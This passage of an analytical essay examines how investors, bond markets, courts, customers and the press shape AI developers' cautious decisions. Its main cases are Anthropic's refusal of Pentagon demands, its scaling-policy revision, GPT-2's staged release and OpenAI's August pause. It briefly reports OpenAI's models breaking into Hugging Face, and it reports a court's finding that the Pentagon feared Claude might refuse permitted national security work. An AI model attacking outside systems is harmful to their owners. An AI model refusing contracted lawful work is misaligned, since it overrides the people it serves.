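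Jiang, Neyland, Wang and Zhang (2026), cited by Allmendinger and colleagues, found that share prices react less to an incident when the company had already disclosed the AI risks involved. This may be because investors had already allowed for the risk, but companies that disclose more AI risks may also be larger, so any one incident would matter less to them. If the first explanation is right, a developer that describes its risks early gives investors a reason to value a later delay, because they already know what the delay is meant to prevent.

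### Interest rates and the release of new models

Share prices are a poor guide to how investors view the risk of human extinction. Suppose two companies' shares will each be worth $100 next year if humanity survives, and ignore interest. With a 1% chance of extinction, both are worth $99 today. If one company's recklessness raises the chance to 2%, both fall to $98, so their relative price doesn't change. Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, derive the general result that the relative prices of assets that pay out at the same time don't depend on the chance of an outcome in which money is worthless. Investors could therefore fear extinction and still not mark down the developer most likely to cause it any further than other companies.

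Interest rates might reveal more. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argue that people who expect to be either much richer or dead have less reason to save, so both expectations should push up real interest rates (rates after inflation). A simple version of the theory is

real interest rate ≈ impatience + 2 × expected growth + yearly chance of an extreme outcome

where the 2 is an assumption about how quickly extra money loses its value to people as they get richer. Chow and colleagues pointed out that real rates over 30 to 50 years were low. Either investors thought transformative AI was a long way off, or they were badly wrong about it.

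Andrews and Farboodi examined 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 when Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released major models. Yields on long-term US government bonds fell around these dates, by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. They fell mainly around releases that led forecasters to expect general AI sooner.

The simple theory predicts the opposite if AI progress makes a boom or a disaster more likely. Taken literally, the result implies that the average release lowered either expected growth by 0.049 percentage points a year or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by 0.098 points. The second number is twice the first because the formula multiplies growth by 2. "Extreme" covers both extinction and abundance so great that saving is pointless, so even if we take the result literally, we can't tell whether investors felt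 safer or had become less hopeful.

Yields could also fall for reasons unrelated to danger. In *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, Kung, Lustig and Paron argue that faster growth makes government debt safer because tax revenue rises much more than spending. Good news about AI would then lower yields even if investors expected more growth.

*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) extended the sample to 47 releases, including 23 open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Yields fell by about 0.1 points around closed releases and rose by about as much around open ones, so the overall effect was close to zero. Investors may consider open models more dangerous or more likely to spread wealth widely, or they may be reacting to how companies will finance the use of open models. The data can't distinguish between these explanations.

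The bond studies are reasonable evidence that investors think AI matters for the whole economy, but they show almost nothing about what investors think of safety, and they cover only AI releases. A direct test would compare yields before and after delays and accidents. The clearest recent date for such a test is the September call for a slowdown, but other news moved interest rates at the same time.

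The gains from releasing models are much easier to see. Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026), in *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*, measured companies' exposure to AI by how much their shares rise when people use more of it. Over the five days around a release by a leading developer, shares in the most exposed companies beat those in the least exposed by 1.7%, or 0.9% after adjustment for other influences. Big technology companies also need the revenue. According to Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, the five largest in America spent $380 billion on capital projects in 2025 and risk bankruptcy unless their profits grow to match.

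### Whether the harm comes back to the company

Defenders of financial materiality reply that harm to others eventually reaches the company through lawsuits, fines and lost customers. Sometimes it clearly does: Meta shut down Facebook's face recognition eight months after a court approved a $650 million privacy settlement, and the driverless-car company Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its vehicles after an accident in October 2023. Companies also disclose discrimination risks more often than they used to, which supports this argument. But the increase followed both ChatGPT's release and several new laws, and Allmendinger and colleagues can't separate the effect of the release from that of the laws.

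*How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?* (Durongkadej, Hu and Wang, 2024) reports an average abnormal loss of 21% after AI incidents. But the study covers only five American financial companies, and it is hard to believe that a typical loss would be that large.

An AI incident can cause a large market loss without doing much harm. *When AI Fails, What Works?* (2026) lists Alphabet's loss of more than $100 billion in market value as an example of what AI incidents cost companies. If this was the fall after Bard's mistake about a telescope, the mistake hurt nobody outside the company.

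Fines are probably too small to close the gap for a major accident. Britain's online safety regulator can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue, and the EU's AI Act allows fines of up to 7% for prohibited uses of AI. For a developer with $50 billion in revenue, a 10% fine is $5 billion. In the earlier example, this would raise the company's share of the damage from $10 billion to $15 billion, but shareholders would not favour the delay until that share reached $50 billion. Limited liability also caps shareholders' losses. If an accident did more damage than the company was worth, the victims or the public would bear the rest.

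Shareholder lawsuits over AI are growing, but they protect investors rather than the people AI might harm. AI cases made up more than 40% of the "Current Trend" category of American securities class actions in 2025, according to Brattle's *How Spillover Effects Can Skew AI Securities Class Actions* (2026). Shareholders bring these suits to recover their own losses when they believe a company misled them. A developer can therefore lower its legal risk by describing a danger accurately, without reducing the danger.

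Regulators could make more of the harm to people outside a company affect its finances. Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues (2025) propose in *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* that the US securities regulator define which AI incidents are material, instead of relying on each company's judgement. Allmendinger and colleagues favour larger consequences as well as more disclosure, since a company can't disclose a financial risk it doesn't face.

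For now, a developer can most easily justify a delay to its shareholders when the potential victim is easy to identify and able to sue. Hugging Face, which OpenAI's models broke into, is such a victim. A delay over hacking ability should therefore be easier to justify than one over disinformation or the concentration of power.

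## Private investors and customers: Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Investors in a company without traded shares can still pressure it, but they do so privately, and outsiders learn of it mostly through leaks. The best-documented AI case is Anthropic's refusal in early 2026 to let the US military use its model Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. Many of Anthropic's investors wanted a settlement, and a few opposed the refusal itself. Anthropic kept both restrictions, and there is no sign that any investor withheld money over them.

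### How investors press a private company

In early 2026 an unhappy investor could not push down Anthropic's share price on an exchange, because it had none. A large investor could phone the chief executive instead, or threaten to stay out of the next funding round or join it only at a lower valuation. Anthropic had recently raised $30 billion at a valuation of $380 billion. If that valuation included the new money, the buyers received

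$30 billion ÷ $380 billion ≈ 7.9%

of the company. At a valuation a quarter lower, the same money would have bought 10.5%, leaving less for everyone who already held shares, including staff. But this threat is weak just after a funding round, when the company has plenty of cash. Existing investors who carry it out also reduce the value of their own shares.

Suppliers of computing power could do more immediate damage. Amazon is both a large shareholder in Anthropic and one of its main suppliers. *Anthropic's investors don't have its back in its fight with the Pentagon* (Albergotti, 2026) describes Anthropic as the largest user of Amazon's Trainium chips. By June, Anthropic had committed more than $100 billion to Amazon's cloud business, according to Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*. It was also reportedly paying $1.25 billion a month for computing power from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company and a direct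 competitor. But Amazon would hurt itself by putting pressure on Anthropic. It marked up its Anthropic shares by $50.5 billion in the second quarter of 2026 alone, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*, which cites Amazon's quarterly filing.

An investor may also buy the company's product or sell it to others. Reuters' *Big tech group supports Anthropic in Pentagon fight* reports that Anthropic first worked with classified information through a supply deal with Amazon. Such an investor has its own government business to protect, and may care more about that than about the company's cautious decision.

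Investors can also talk to reporters anonymously. That lets them criticise a chief executive in public without starting an open fight.

### The demand, the refusal and the blacklist

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's usage policy for military work already prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. These facts were undisputed in court, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). But Anthropic couldn't see how the military used Claude, and it had no technical means of stopping a prohibited use.

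In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but refused to give up two, on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, where a mistake could be grave, and that existing law was not written for the surveillance that AI makes possible. From December he exchanged draft contract language with Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering. In January the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered the Pentagon to put a clause allowing any lawful use into every contract for AI services.

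Defence officials told Albergotti's publication, Semafor, that Anthropic's restrictions were unnecessary because the law already forbade both uses. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that later supported the government in court, had a better argument. It accepts that a company may decline military business, but objects to a supplier becoming embedded in military systems while keeping a "private veto over lawful operations". Michael gave this worry some support when he said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the military would have to call the company in real time for permission to make an exception. Amodei replied publicly that the restrictions covered broad areas of use and gave Anthropic no part in operational decisions. He also repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier.

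On 24 February, Hegseth gave Amodei until 5 p.m. on the 27th to accept. If Anthropic refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners and other agencies, or he might instead invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence requires. The two threats are hard to reconcile because they treat Anthropic as both a danger to national security and essential to it.

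Amodei publicly refused on 26 February, saying Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree. The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the designation and said that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. He signed the formal papers on 3 March. Congress wrote the rule to stop adversaries from sabotaging military systems. *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as 'supply chain risk'* (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026) calls its use here unprecedented.

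Hegseth's order to contractors posed the greatest danger to Anthropic. Amazon does business with the military, so the order, read literally, would have stopped it from selling computing power to Anthropic. Anthropic replied that Hegseth had no authority to impose such a broad ban, because a designation could cover only the use of Claude in Pentagon contracts.

### The contract and the sales at risk

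The contract was worth roughly 1% of Anthropic's annual revenue, according to Bloomberg figures cited by Mathews (2026), in *Anthropic’s investors could be the key to ending its Pentagon standoff*. Even that may be too high. The $200 million was a maximum spread over two years, and by early March Anthropic's sales were running at about $19 billion a year:

$100 million ÷ $19 billion ≈ 0.5%

Business customers provided about 80% of Anthropic's revenue, or roughly $15.2 billion a year. If the designation had driven away 1% of that, the company would have lost $152 million a year, more than the contract could bring in.

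Anthropic told the court that the full set of measures could cost it 50% to 100% of its revenue from defence contractors and similar clients, and reduce its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars. More than a hundred business customers had contacted it with doubts about being associated with the company. One partner had already replaced Claude with a competitor's model for non-defence work with the Food and Drug Administration. As the plaintiff, Anthropic had a strong incentive to make the damage look large, but the government offered no evidence against these estimates.

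### What the investors did

Most of the evidence about Anthropic's largest investors comes from unnamed sources. Reuters reported on 4 March that Amodei had discussed the dispute with Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy. The venture capital firms Lightspeed and Iconiq were also in contact with Anthropic's executives, and one source said they were discussing possible solutions with other investors. Two sources said some investors had approached their contacts in the Trump administration to ease tensions.

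Seven people told Reuters that investors had repeated their support for Anthropic while asking it to find a solution. The investors mainly wanted to prevent a ban covering all Pentagon contractors. Anthropic might have achieved that by giving up its restrictions, but it could also do so by winning in court or persuading the Pentagon to narrow the ban, so investors who urged de-escalation were not necessarily asking it to give in.

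Other investors kept quiet. Two people briefed on a meeting between Jassy and Hegseth told Albergotti that Jassy declined to take Anthropic's side when the company came up. One investor feared that speaking out would inflame the administration. Another said Anthropic had asked for silence, which makes it hard to treat silence as disapproval. Amazon did object indirectly, through a trade group that also includes Nvidia. The group wrote to Hegseth that it was concerned about designating a company over a contract dispute, but did not name Anthropic.

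A few investors spoke under their own names. Jacques Tohme of the firm Amerocap told Mathews that he disagreed with Anthropic's position. J.D. Russell of Alpha Funds respected it but thought the company had to be realistic about America's adversaries, who were pursuing the same capabilities with fewer limits. He expected that losing "really just one contract" would do Anthropic little harm. Patrick Hable of 3 Comma Capital expected the publicity to benefit Anthropic on balance, and said Amodei had done the right thing even if it didn't. Another investor, Alberto Emprin, defended Amodei in a newsletter.

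None of these four appears to have been among Anthropic's largest shareholders, and Mathews notes that the views of the largest would outweigh those of the roughly 270 others. So the investors who explained their positions publicly had little power over the company, and the evidence about the largest shareholders is secondhand.

### The refusal and Amodei's manner

Several investors objected to how Amodei had refused but said little against the refusal itself. Some told Reuters they were frustrated that he had antagonised Pentagon officials instead of cultivating them, and one person briefed on the matter called it "an ego and diplomacy problem". Russell was disappointed that the two sides were airing national security matters in public. Tohme is the only named investor who plainly opposed the refusal.

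This difference matters because a company can become more diplomatic without changing its policy. On 5 March, Amodei apologised for a leaked internal memo in which he had attacked OpenAI and suggested that the government was punishing Anthropic for not giving Trump "dictator-like praise". He also said Anthropic would challenge the designation in court. Even some of the frustrated investors thought he could not be seen to give in, because that would alienate staff and the customers who had chosen Anthropic for his stance.

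The investors who complained about Anthropic's tone may have been right that it harmed the company. In his memo justifying the designation, Michael gave Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as one reason the risk had grown. The private emails had been respectful throughout, and Rita Lin, the federal judge in California who wrote the August order, concluded that the government was punishing Anthropic for criticising it publicly. If she was right, Anthropic might have lost the contract and little else by refusing more quietly. The government denied that it was punishing Anthropic and said it would have seen the same risk if the company had made no public statements.

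### The courts and the Pentagon after March

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the government had relied on two different laws. In California, Lin suspended the measures on 26 March and ruled on 27 August that they were unlawful retaliation for protected speech. Her ruling covered the ban on use by federal agencies, Hegseth's order to contractors, and one version of the designation. It left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

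The appeals court in Washington, D.C., was more sympathetic to the government. In April it refused to suspend the other version of the designation, calling the danger to Anthropic a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" (Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). On 25 September it upheld that version by two votes to one. The majority found that the Pentagon had reasonably feared Anthropic might design Claude to refuse national security work that its contracts allowed (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The Pentagon could therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and barring it from defence work.

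On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Vincent (2026) reported in *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision in Anthropic-Pentagon fight* that a bipartisan group of 17 former officials supported the request and warned that the ruling threatened all defence contractors. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree to rehear the case.

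The two sides were closer to a deal than their public quarrel suggested. On the morning of 4 March, a day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael wrote to Amodei in an email about the latest draft contract that "we are very close here". It is unclear how much that draft would have changed the two restrictions, so Anthropic might still have accepted a compromise if the talks had continued.

Other parts of the government kept working with Anthropic. In April the National Security Agency and NASA reportedly began using Mythos, Anthropic's model with advanced hacking abilities, and Amodei had friendly talks at the White House. But by mid-June the Pentagon had moved at least two-thirds of its AI work off Anthropic's models, and Hegseth wrote that it had thrown the company out "forever" (Fortune, 2026). *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026)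 reported that officials in September expected to finish moving all classified work by October.

### Sales, funding and public support

Anthropic's business kept growing, although investors had feared it would collapse. Its annualised revenue, which projects recent sales over a full year, rose from about $14 billion in February to $19 billion in early March and $47 billion by the start of June, according to Particle News and Reuters. In May it raised another $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion, two and a half times February's. In November it went public at a price above its expected range, which valued it at $1.5 trillion, according to AP's *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026). Existing shareholders supplied only about 2.4% of the shares on sale, based on figures from Anthropic (2026).

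The refusal may still have harmed Anthropic. Demand for AI coding tools was growing quickly, and the company might have grown faster without the dispute. Lin also rejected the government's argument that Anthropic's rising valuation showed there was no harm, because her injunction had blocked most of the measures since March. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned in its prospectus of "significant reputational harm" from the dispute, however the cases end, and said customers might delay purchases or demand extra contractual protection. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company also warned more generally of political backlash against its views on AI safety.

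Many consumers rallied to Anthropic. In the first week of March, more than a million people signed up for Claude each day, and it became the top AI app in Apple's store in more than 20 countries. Supporters chalked thank-you messages outside the company's San Francisco offices. The sign-ups are a poor measure of public opinion, because people who disapproved of the refusal had no equivalent way to show it. They also brought in limited money, since consumers and other non-business users provided only about a fifth of revenue. They may have mattered mainly because they reassured staff and investors that the refusal had a commercial upside.

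Support for Anthropic in Washington crossed party lines. Former CIA director Michael Hayden and other former defence officials wrote to Congress against the designation, and a former Republican official at the Federal Trade Commission called it "massive overreach". They were mostly defending a company's right to refuse a contract without being punished, a position people could hold whatever they thought of autonomous weapons.

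### OpenAI's agreement

Hours after Trump's order on 27 February, OpenAI announced that it had agreed to supply AI for the Pentagon's classified work. Altman said the agreement prohibited domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, and an OpenAI policy official said the company's red lines were the same as Anthropic's. If they were the same, it is puzzling that the Pentagon accepted them from OpenAI after punishing Anthropic for requesting them.

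The Pentagon may have accepted OpenAI's terms but not Anthropic's because of their wording. Altman said the Pentagon already reflected these principles "in law and policy", whereas Anthropic wanted explicit exceptions to lawful use. Amodei's main concern was surveillance that the law permits, and a promise to follow existing law would give little protection against that. In the leaked memo he dismissed OpenAI's safeguards as "safety theater", though as a rival he was not a neutral judge. Lin's explanation would also fit, since OpenAI had not spent weeks criticising the Pentagon in public.

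OpenAI gained the business but lost some goodwill. Claude overtook ChatGPT in Apple's app store within days. OpenAI soon had to amend the agreement, and Altman admitted he shouldn't have rushed a deal that "looked opportunistic and sloppy". OpenAI also argued that the Pentagon should lift Anthropic's designation, and some of its employees filed a court brief supporting Anthropic.

OpenAI kept its place at the Pentagon despite the bad publicity. The State Department had switched to OpenAI by early March. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reported that on 31 August the Pentagon added ChatGPT and Grok, Musk's chatbot, to a staff AI portal that already offered Google's Gemini. Public criticism got OpenAI to revise its terms, but the Pentagon's demand for AI gave the company a strong reason to remain a supplier.

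### Why the refusal lasted

As of early December 2026, Anthropic had not given up either restriction. The refusal was narrow, because Anthropic had already agreed to drop most of its other limits on military use. The company also changed its own safety pledge in the same weeks as the refusal. The refusal reduced the risk less than Anthropic might have hoped, since the Pentagon could turn to other suppliers. How much protection remains depends on those suppliers' contracts.

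The small size of the contract is probably the most important reason. Anthropic could easily give up 0.5% of its revenue, and the larger threat to its business sales lasted only a month before the California court blocked most of it. Anthropic had also just raised $30 billion, so investors had little leverage. A company with the same convictions that was running out of cash in February might have chosen differently.

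Investors were also too divided to force a reversal. When Altman lost his job in 2023, OpenAI's investors broadly agreed that he should return, and they helped reinstate him within days. Anthropic's investors disagreed about whether the refusal was wrong, badly handled or good for business. Those with the most money at stake also had reason to fear that giving in could drive away the researchers who made the company valuable.

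Accepting Hegseth's terms might not have ended the punishment either. He had promised in February that Anthropic could avoid it by accepting them, but the government later told the court that the company might secretly alter Claude regardless of its contract. Lin took this as a concession that accepting the terms would not have saved the company. This reduced the reward for later reversing Amodei's original choice, though it can't explain why he made it.

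Amodei's own commitment mattered too, and it is hard to separate from these circumstances. He refused before he knew about the surge in sign-ups or the court's help. He also said in Anthropic's court filings that dropping the restrictions would contradict the purpose for which he and his colleagues founded the company.

### Customers and pacing in September

The Pentagon refusal directly affected one customer, while a slower release schedule affects every customer waiting for a better model, including those with no view on AI safety. In September 2026, after Amodei and Altman endorsed pacing, Hornstein reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI ‘Pacing’ Spooks Some Startup Customers* that the talk had worried some startups that buy the two companies' models.

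Their worry is understandable, because a startup may have promised its own customers a feature that works only if the next model is more reliable, and it may run out of money if that model arrives six months late. A large company can usually wait. But pacing would leave today's models available, so it should worry a startup that depends on rapid improvement much more than one whose product already works.

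Anthropic's customers had faced a worse interruption in June. Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department restricted exports of two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and that Anthropic switched both off for everyone to ensure compliance. The government later lifted the restrictions and Anthropic restored the models. But customers had seen that they could lose a model they relied on for reasons outside their control, and some probably heard the September announcements with that in mind.

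A sensible response is to build products that can run on several companies' models. Lockheed Martin expected little trouble from dropping Claude in March because it did not depend on any single supplier, and the Pentagon adopted the same approach after the dispute. Easier switching makes it more expensive for a developer to delay alone, so Anthropic and OpenAI have a stronger commercial reason to want their rivals to slow down too.

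## How press coverage describes and affects cautious decisions

Most customers and investors hear about an AI company's caution from journalists, who can describe the same delay as prudent, weak or cynical. Research on other industries shows that press coverage can make managers reverse a decision, mainly when it reaches people with power over those managers. Companies also respond to coverage with changes that only look like improvements. Journalists have suggested very different motives for cautious decisions in AI, but there is little sign that their coverage made a company keep or abandon such a decision.

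### Coverage that changed decisions

Russia around 2000 is a useful test of the press's influence because courts and regulators there did little to protect small shareholders. *The Corporate Governance Role of the Media* (Dyck, Volchkova and Zingales, 2008) studied violations of shareholders' rights by Russian companies between 1999 and 2002. Companies were more likely to reverse a violation if British and American newspapers had covered it more.

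Newspapers might simply cover the worst abuses, which regulators would have stopped anyway. To account for this, the researchers used the holdings of Hermitage, an investment fund that tried to shame companies by telling foreign reporters about their abuses. Hermitage lobbied about companies whose shares it owned, so its holdings at the start of the period helped to predict coverage regardless of how severe a later abuse was. The effect remained when the researchers used only the part of the coverage that these holdings predicted. Coverage seemed to work partly by damaging companies' reputations abroad and partly by forcing regulators to act. The method is imperfect because Hermitage could also pressure companies directly.

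Press coverage can matter even when it contains little new information. Joe, Louis and Robinson (2009), in *Managers' and Investors' Responses to Media Exposure of Board Ineffectiveness*, studied companies that appeared on published lists of the worst boards. The ratings were subjective, and earlier research suggested that such ratings gave investors little information. The companies still took corrective action after the lists appeared, and their shareholders gained. Individual investors reacted negatively to the lists, while investment firms behaved as if they expected the companies to improve. This is weaker evidence than the Russian study, since a company with a notoriously bad board may have other reasons to change it.

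Takeovers show how the press and the stock market can work together. Liu and McConnell (2013), in *The Role of the Media in Corporate Governance*, examined 636 large acquisition attempts by American companies between 1990 and 2010. They wanted to know when managers abandon a deal that investors dislike. A simplified version of their test is

chance of abandoning = a + (b + c × coverage) × fall in share price

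Here b is how strongly managers respond to a fall in the share price when there is no coverage, and c is how much every ten articles add to that response. Suppose b is 1 and c is 0.5. A 6% fall then raises the chance of abandoning the deal by 6 percentage points if nobody writes about it, but by 12 points if reporters write 20 articles. These numbers are invented, but Liu and McConnell did find that managers were more sensitive to a falling share price when coverage was heavier and more negative. They think this is because managers have more reputation to lose by going ahead with a bad deal when the press is covering it.

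### Coverage that changed appearances

Companies can also earn praise from reporters for largely symbolic changes. Bednar (2012), in *Watchdog or Lapdog?*, found that companies received more favourable coverage when they made their boards more independent on paper. A director may have no business ties to a company but still be a friend of its chief executive, and reporters can easily check the business ties but rarely the friendship. This coverage in turn benefited the people in charge, partly by lowering the risk that the board would dismiss the chief executive.

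*Public Opinion and Executive Compensation* (Kuhnen and Niessen, 2012) found that after more negative coverage, companies cut stock options, the most criticised part of executives' pay, but raised less controversial parts such as salary, and total pay did not change. *The Power of the Pen and Executive Compensation* (Core, Guay and Larcker, 2008) examined more than 11,000 articles on executive pay and found little evidence that companies reduced excessive pay or replaced chief executives in response to bad press.

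Coverage therefore seems to change a company's conduct when it reaches someone who can hurt the managers, and when outsiders can see whether the company has done what they wanted. An abandoned takeover is hard to fake. A lower injury rate is also hard to fake, which may be why injuries rose after local newspapers closed. When outsiders can see only a substitute for what they care about, such as formal independence, companies tend to improve the substitute.

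AI safety is similar to board independence in this respect. A reporter can confirm that a company has published a safety framework or set up a monitoring system, but can't easily find out whether its models are safe.

In these studies, the press mostly criticised managers for things that hurt shareholders, so reporters and shareholders were on the same side. But shareholders may dislike a cautious AI decision because of its cost. If Liu and McConnell's result carries over, a listed developer would be most likely to abandon a delay when its share price falls and the press is hostile. The same pressure that stops bad takeovers could then make developers abandon delays that were worthwhile. Nobody has tested this yet, because OpenAI's best-known delays happened while it had no listed shares.

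### GPT-2, the model "too dangerous to release"

The argument over whether AI companies use caution as publicity goes back at least to 14 February 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write fairly convincing paragraphs. The full model had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. OpenAI released a version less than a tenth of that size but withheld the full one because it worried that people would use it to produce fake news, spam and other deceptive text.

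The Guardian's headline about GPT-2 was "New AI fake text generator may be too dangerous to release, say creators". This suggests that OpenAI had a responsible motive. The article's quotations came from OpenAI's own staff, including Dario Amodei, then its research director. The headline didn't mention that anyone could download a smaller version of the model that day.

Many AI researchers criticized OpenAI's decision to withhold the full model. Anima Anandkumar, a professor at the California Institute of Technology who also led research at Nvidia, accused OpenAI of hyping its work, spreading fear and making it harder for other scientists to reproduce the results. Others called the decision a publicity stunt. OpenAI added to the criticism by letting some reporters try the full model while most researchers had no access to it.

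OpenAI then released the model in stages, with larger versions in May and August 2019 and the full one on 5 November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far. It also reported a survey in which people rated the full model's text 6.91 out of 10 for credibility, against 6.72 for the next largest version, so the last step added little danger from more believable text. Before the full release, two Brown University graduates had built and released a copy of similar size, using about $50,000 worth of computing.

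It is hard to tell whether OpenAI kept this decision in the sense used here, because it never said what evidence would justify a full release. In February it had promised only to discuss its strategy again in six months. The mockery may have encouraged it to move faster, but the Brown copy would have too, because it made holding back the original almost pointless.

The case doesn't settle whether OpenAI was motivated by safety or publicity either. OpenAI gave up little by being cautious, since it had no plans to sell GPT-2, and publicity was valuable. It set up a profit-making arm in March 2019, and Microsoft invested $1 billion in July. But OpenAI also spent nine months studying misuse with outside researchers, which it didn't need to do for publicity it had already received. It probably had both motives.

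### Anthropic's pledge to stop training

GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the first version of Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, defined levels of model capability and the safeguards each would require. Anthropic promised to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

Anthropic's promise to pause was worded slightly more softly than most people remembered. According to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, the company had written that its system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety fell behind. Anthropic described the promise more firmly when it revised the policy in October 2024, saying it was maintaining its commitment "not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards", as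 quoted in *Anthropic announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy*.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that promise. It separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it adds a safety roadmap and regular risk reports, with rules for outside review. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Rolls Back AI Safety Pledge* reports that Anthropic also promised to match or surpass competitors' safety efforts, and to delay development under certain conditions. The two rules can be put side by side:

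- Old rule: pause if adequate safeguards are not ready.
- New rule: delay if Anthropic's leaders think it is ahead in the AI race and also think the risk of catastrophe is significant.

The new rule is much weaker. If Anthropic were slightly behind a rival, this clause would not require it to delay a model, even if its leaders believed the model might cause a catastrophe.

TIME broke the story, reporting in its headline that Anthropic had dropped its "flagship safety pledge". PC Gamer added in its headline that the company had done so because the promise was "basically pointless" while everybody else raced ahead. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* is worded more mildly but still suggests a commercial motive. Anthropic (2026) called its own announcement "Version 3.0" and said it wanted to reinforce what had worked and improve the rest.

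Anthropic's main argument was that no one would be safer if it stopped alone. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". In the new policy, which Axios quoted in August, Anthropic argues that the world could become less safe if one developer paused while less careful ones continued. This is a serious argument, but it depends on Anthropic being more careful than the companies that would overtake it, and nearly every developer believes it is more careful than its competitors.

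GovAI describes a second justification, that rigid commitments create perverse incentives. If a company must stop when a model crosses some threshold, the people who test the model have a strong reason to decide that it hasn't. A softer rule might therefore produce more honest risk assessments, but it also removes the requirement to stop, which made the assessments important.

People who knew the policy well disagreed about whether Anthropic had broken a promise. Holden Karnofsky, an Anthropic employee who had advocated the change, wrote in a personal capacity in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company had always been able to revise the policy. Earlier versions mentioned that it might drop key commitments if other developers weren't making similar ones. A critic commented on the post that Anthropic employees had repeatedly described the policy as an explicit commitment and had told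 him to hold the company to it. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz focused mainly on whether people could still trust Anthropic's promises.

The word "dropped" is accurate, judging by the texts alone. Whether Anthropic broke its word is more debatable, because the policy included a right to revise it. But a company that advertises a commitment and leaves the exceptions in the small print has little reason to complain when journalists report the commitment without the exceptions.

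Enterprise AI World's headline was more misleading. It described the change as coming "amid threats" from the Defense Department, because Hegseth gave Anthropic an ultimatum the same day. Readers could easily conclude that the Pentagon had forced the change. But Hegseth's demand concerned military uses of Claude, not when Anthropic would stop training, and Anthropic refused it. The policy would also have taken time to draft, and Karnofsky's reasons for it had nothing to do with military contracts.

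The criticism didn't lead Anthropic to restore its pause commitment. Anthropic published four more revisions of the policy by 8 July, according to the July version's changelog, and in August Axios still described the commitment as rolled back. Even without such a commitment, Anthropic announced on 30 November that it had delayed pre-training of its next model until at least January. Pre-training is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge collection of text and other data.

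### OpenAI's August pause and the release of Astra

The Axios article whose headline described OpenAI as blinking first also reported two more favorable views of the August pause. Toner saw it as a good sign, and Freedman argued that it stopped even more researchers from leaving. Freedman's argument was plausible because the company had recently lost its heads of ethics and safety systems and two other senior people who had worked on safety or alignment.

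The article left out the important fact that OpenAI's own rules called for a slowdown. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, reported that the Preparedness Framework had committed the company to pausing development once a model reached the Critical threshold. OpenAI wrote that rule in 2023, so following it isn't clearly a sign that the company lost its nerve. Forlini also noted that this was OpenAI's first pause in any development for safety reasons, and listed what the company still hadn't explained about the attack on Hugging Face, including what it had asked its models to do.

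OpenAI emphasised different causes for its new safety measures at different times. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports the company's statement that the measures were not simply a reaction to the attack. But OpenAI also named the attack as one of two developments that had added urgency, and said it had stopped some work immediately afterwards. The statement is therefore fair, but a reader who saw only that would underestimate the attack's role.

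The two-week pause ended before OpenAI announced it, so hostile coverage could hardly have shortened it. No evidence links the headlines to the restart of the largest training run ten days after the announcement.

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after first announcing that it might be too capable at hacking. According to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*, the release had these conditions:

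- A limited group of business customers got the model first, and paying ChatGPT users and developers would follow within days.
- The general version would refuse advanced cybersecurity tasks.
- Only certain partners would get its strongest hacking abilities.
- The US government reviewed it beforehand under a voluntary agreement whose details were secret.

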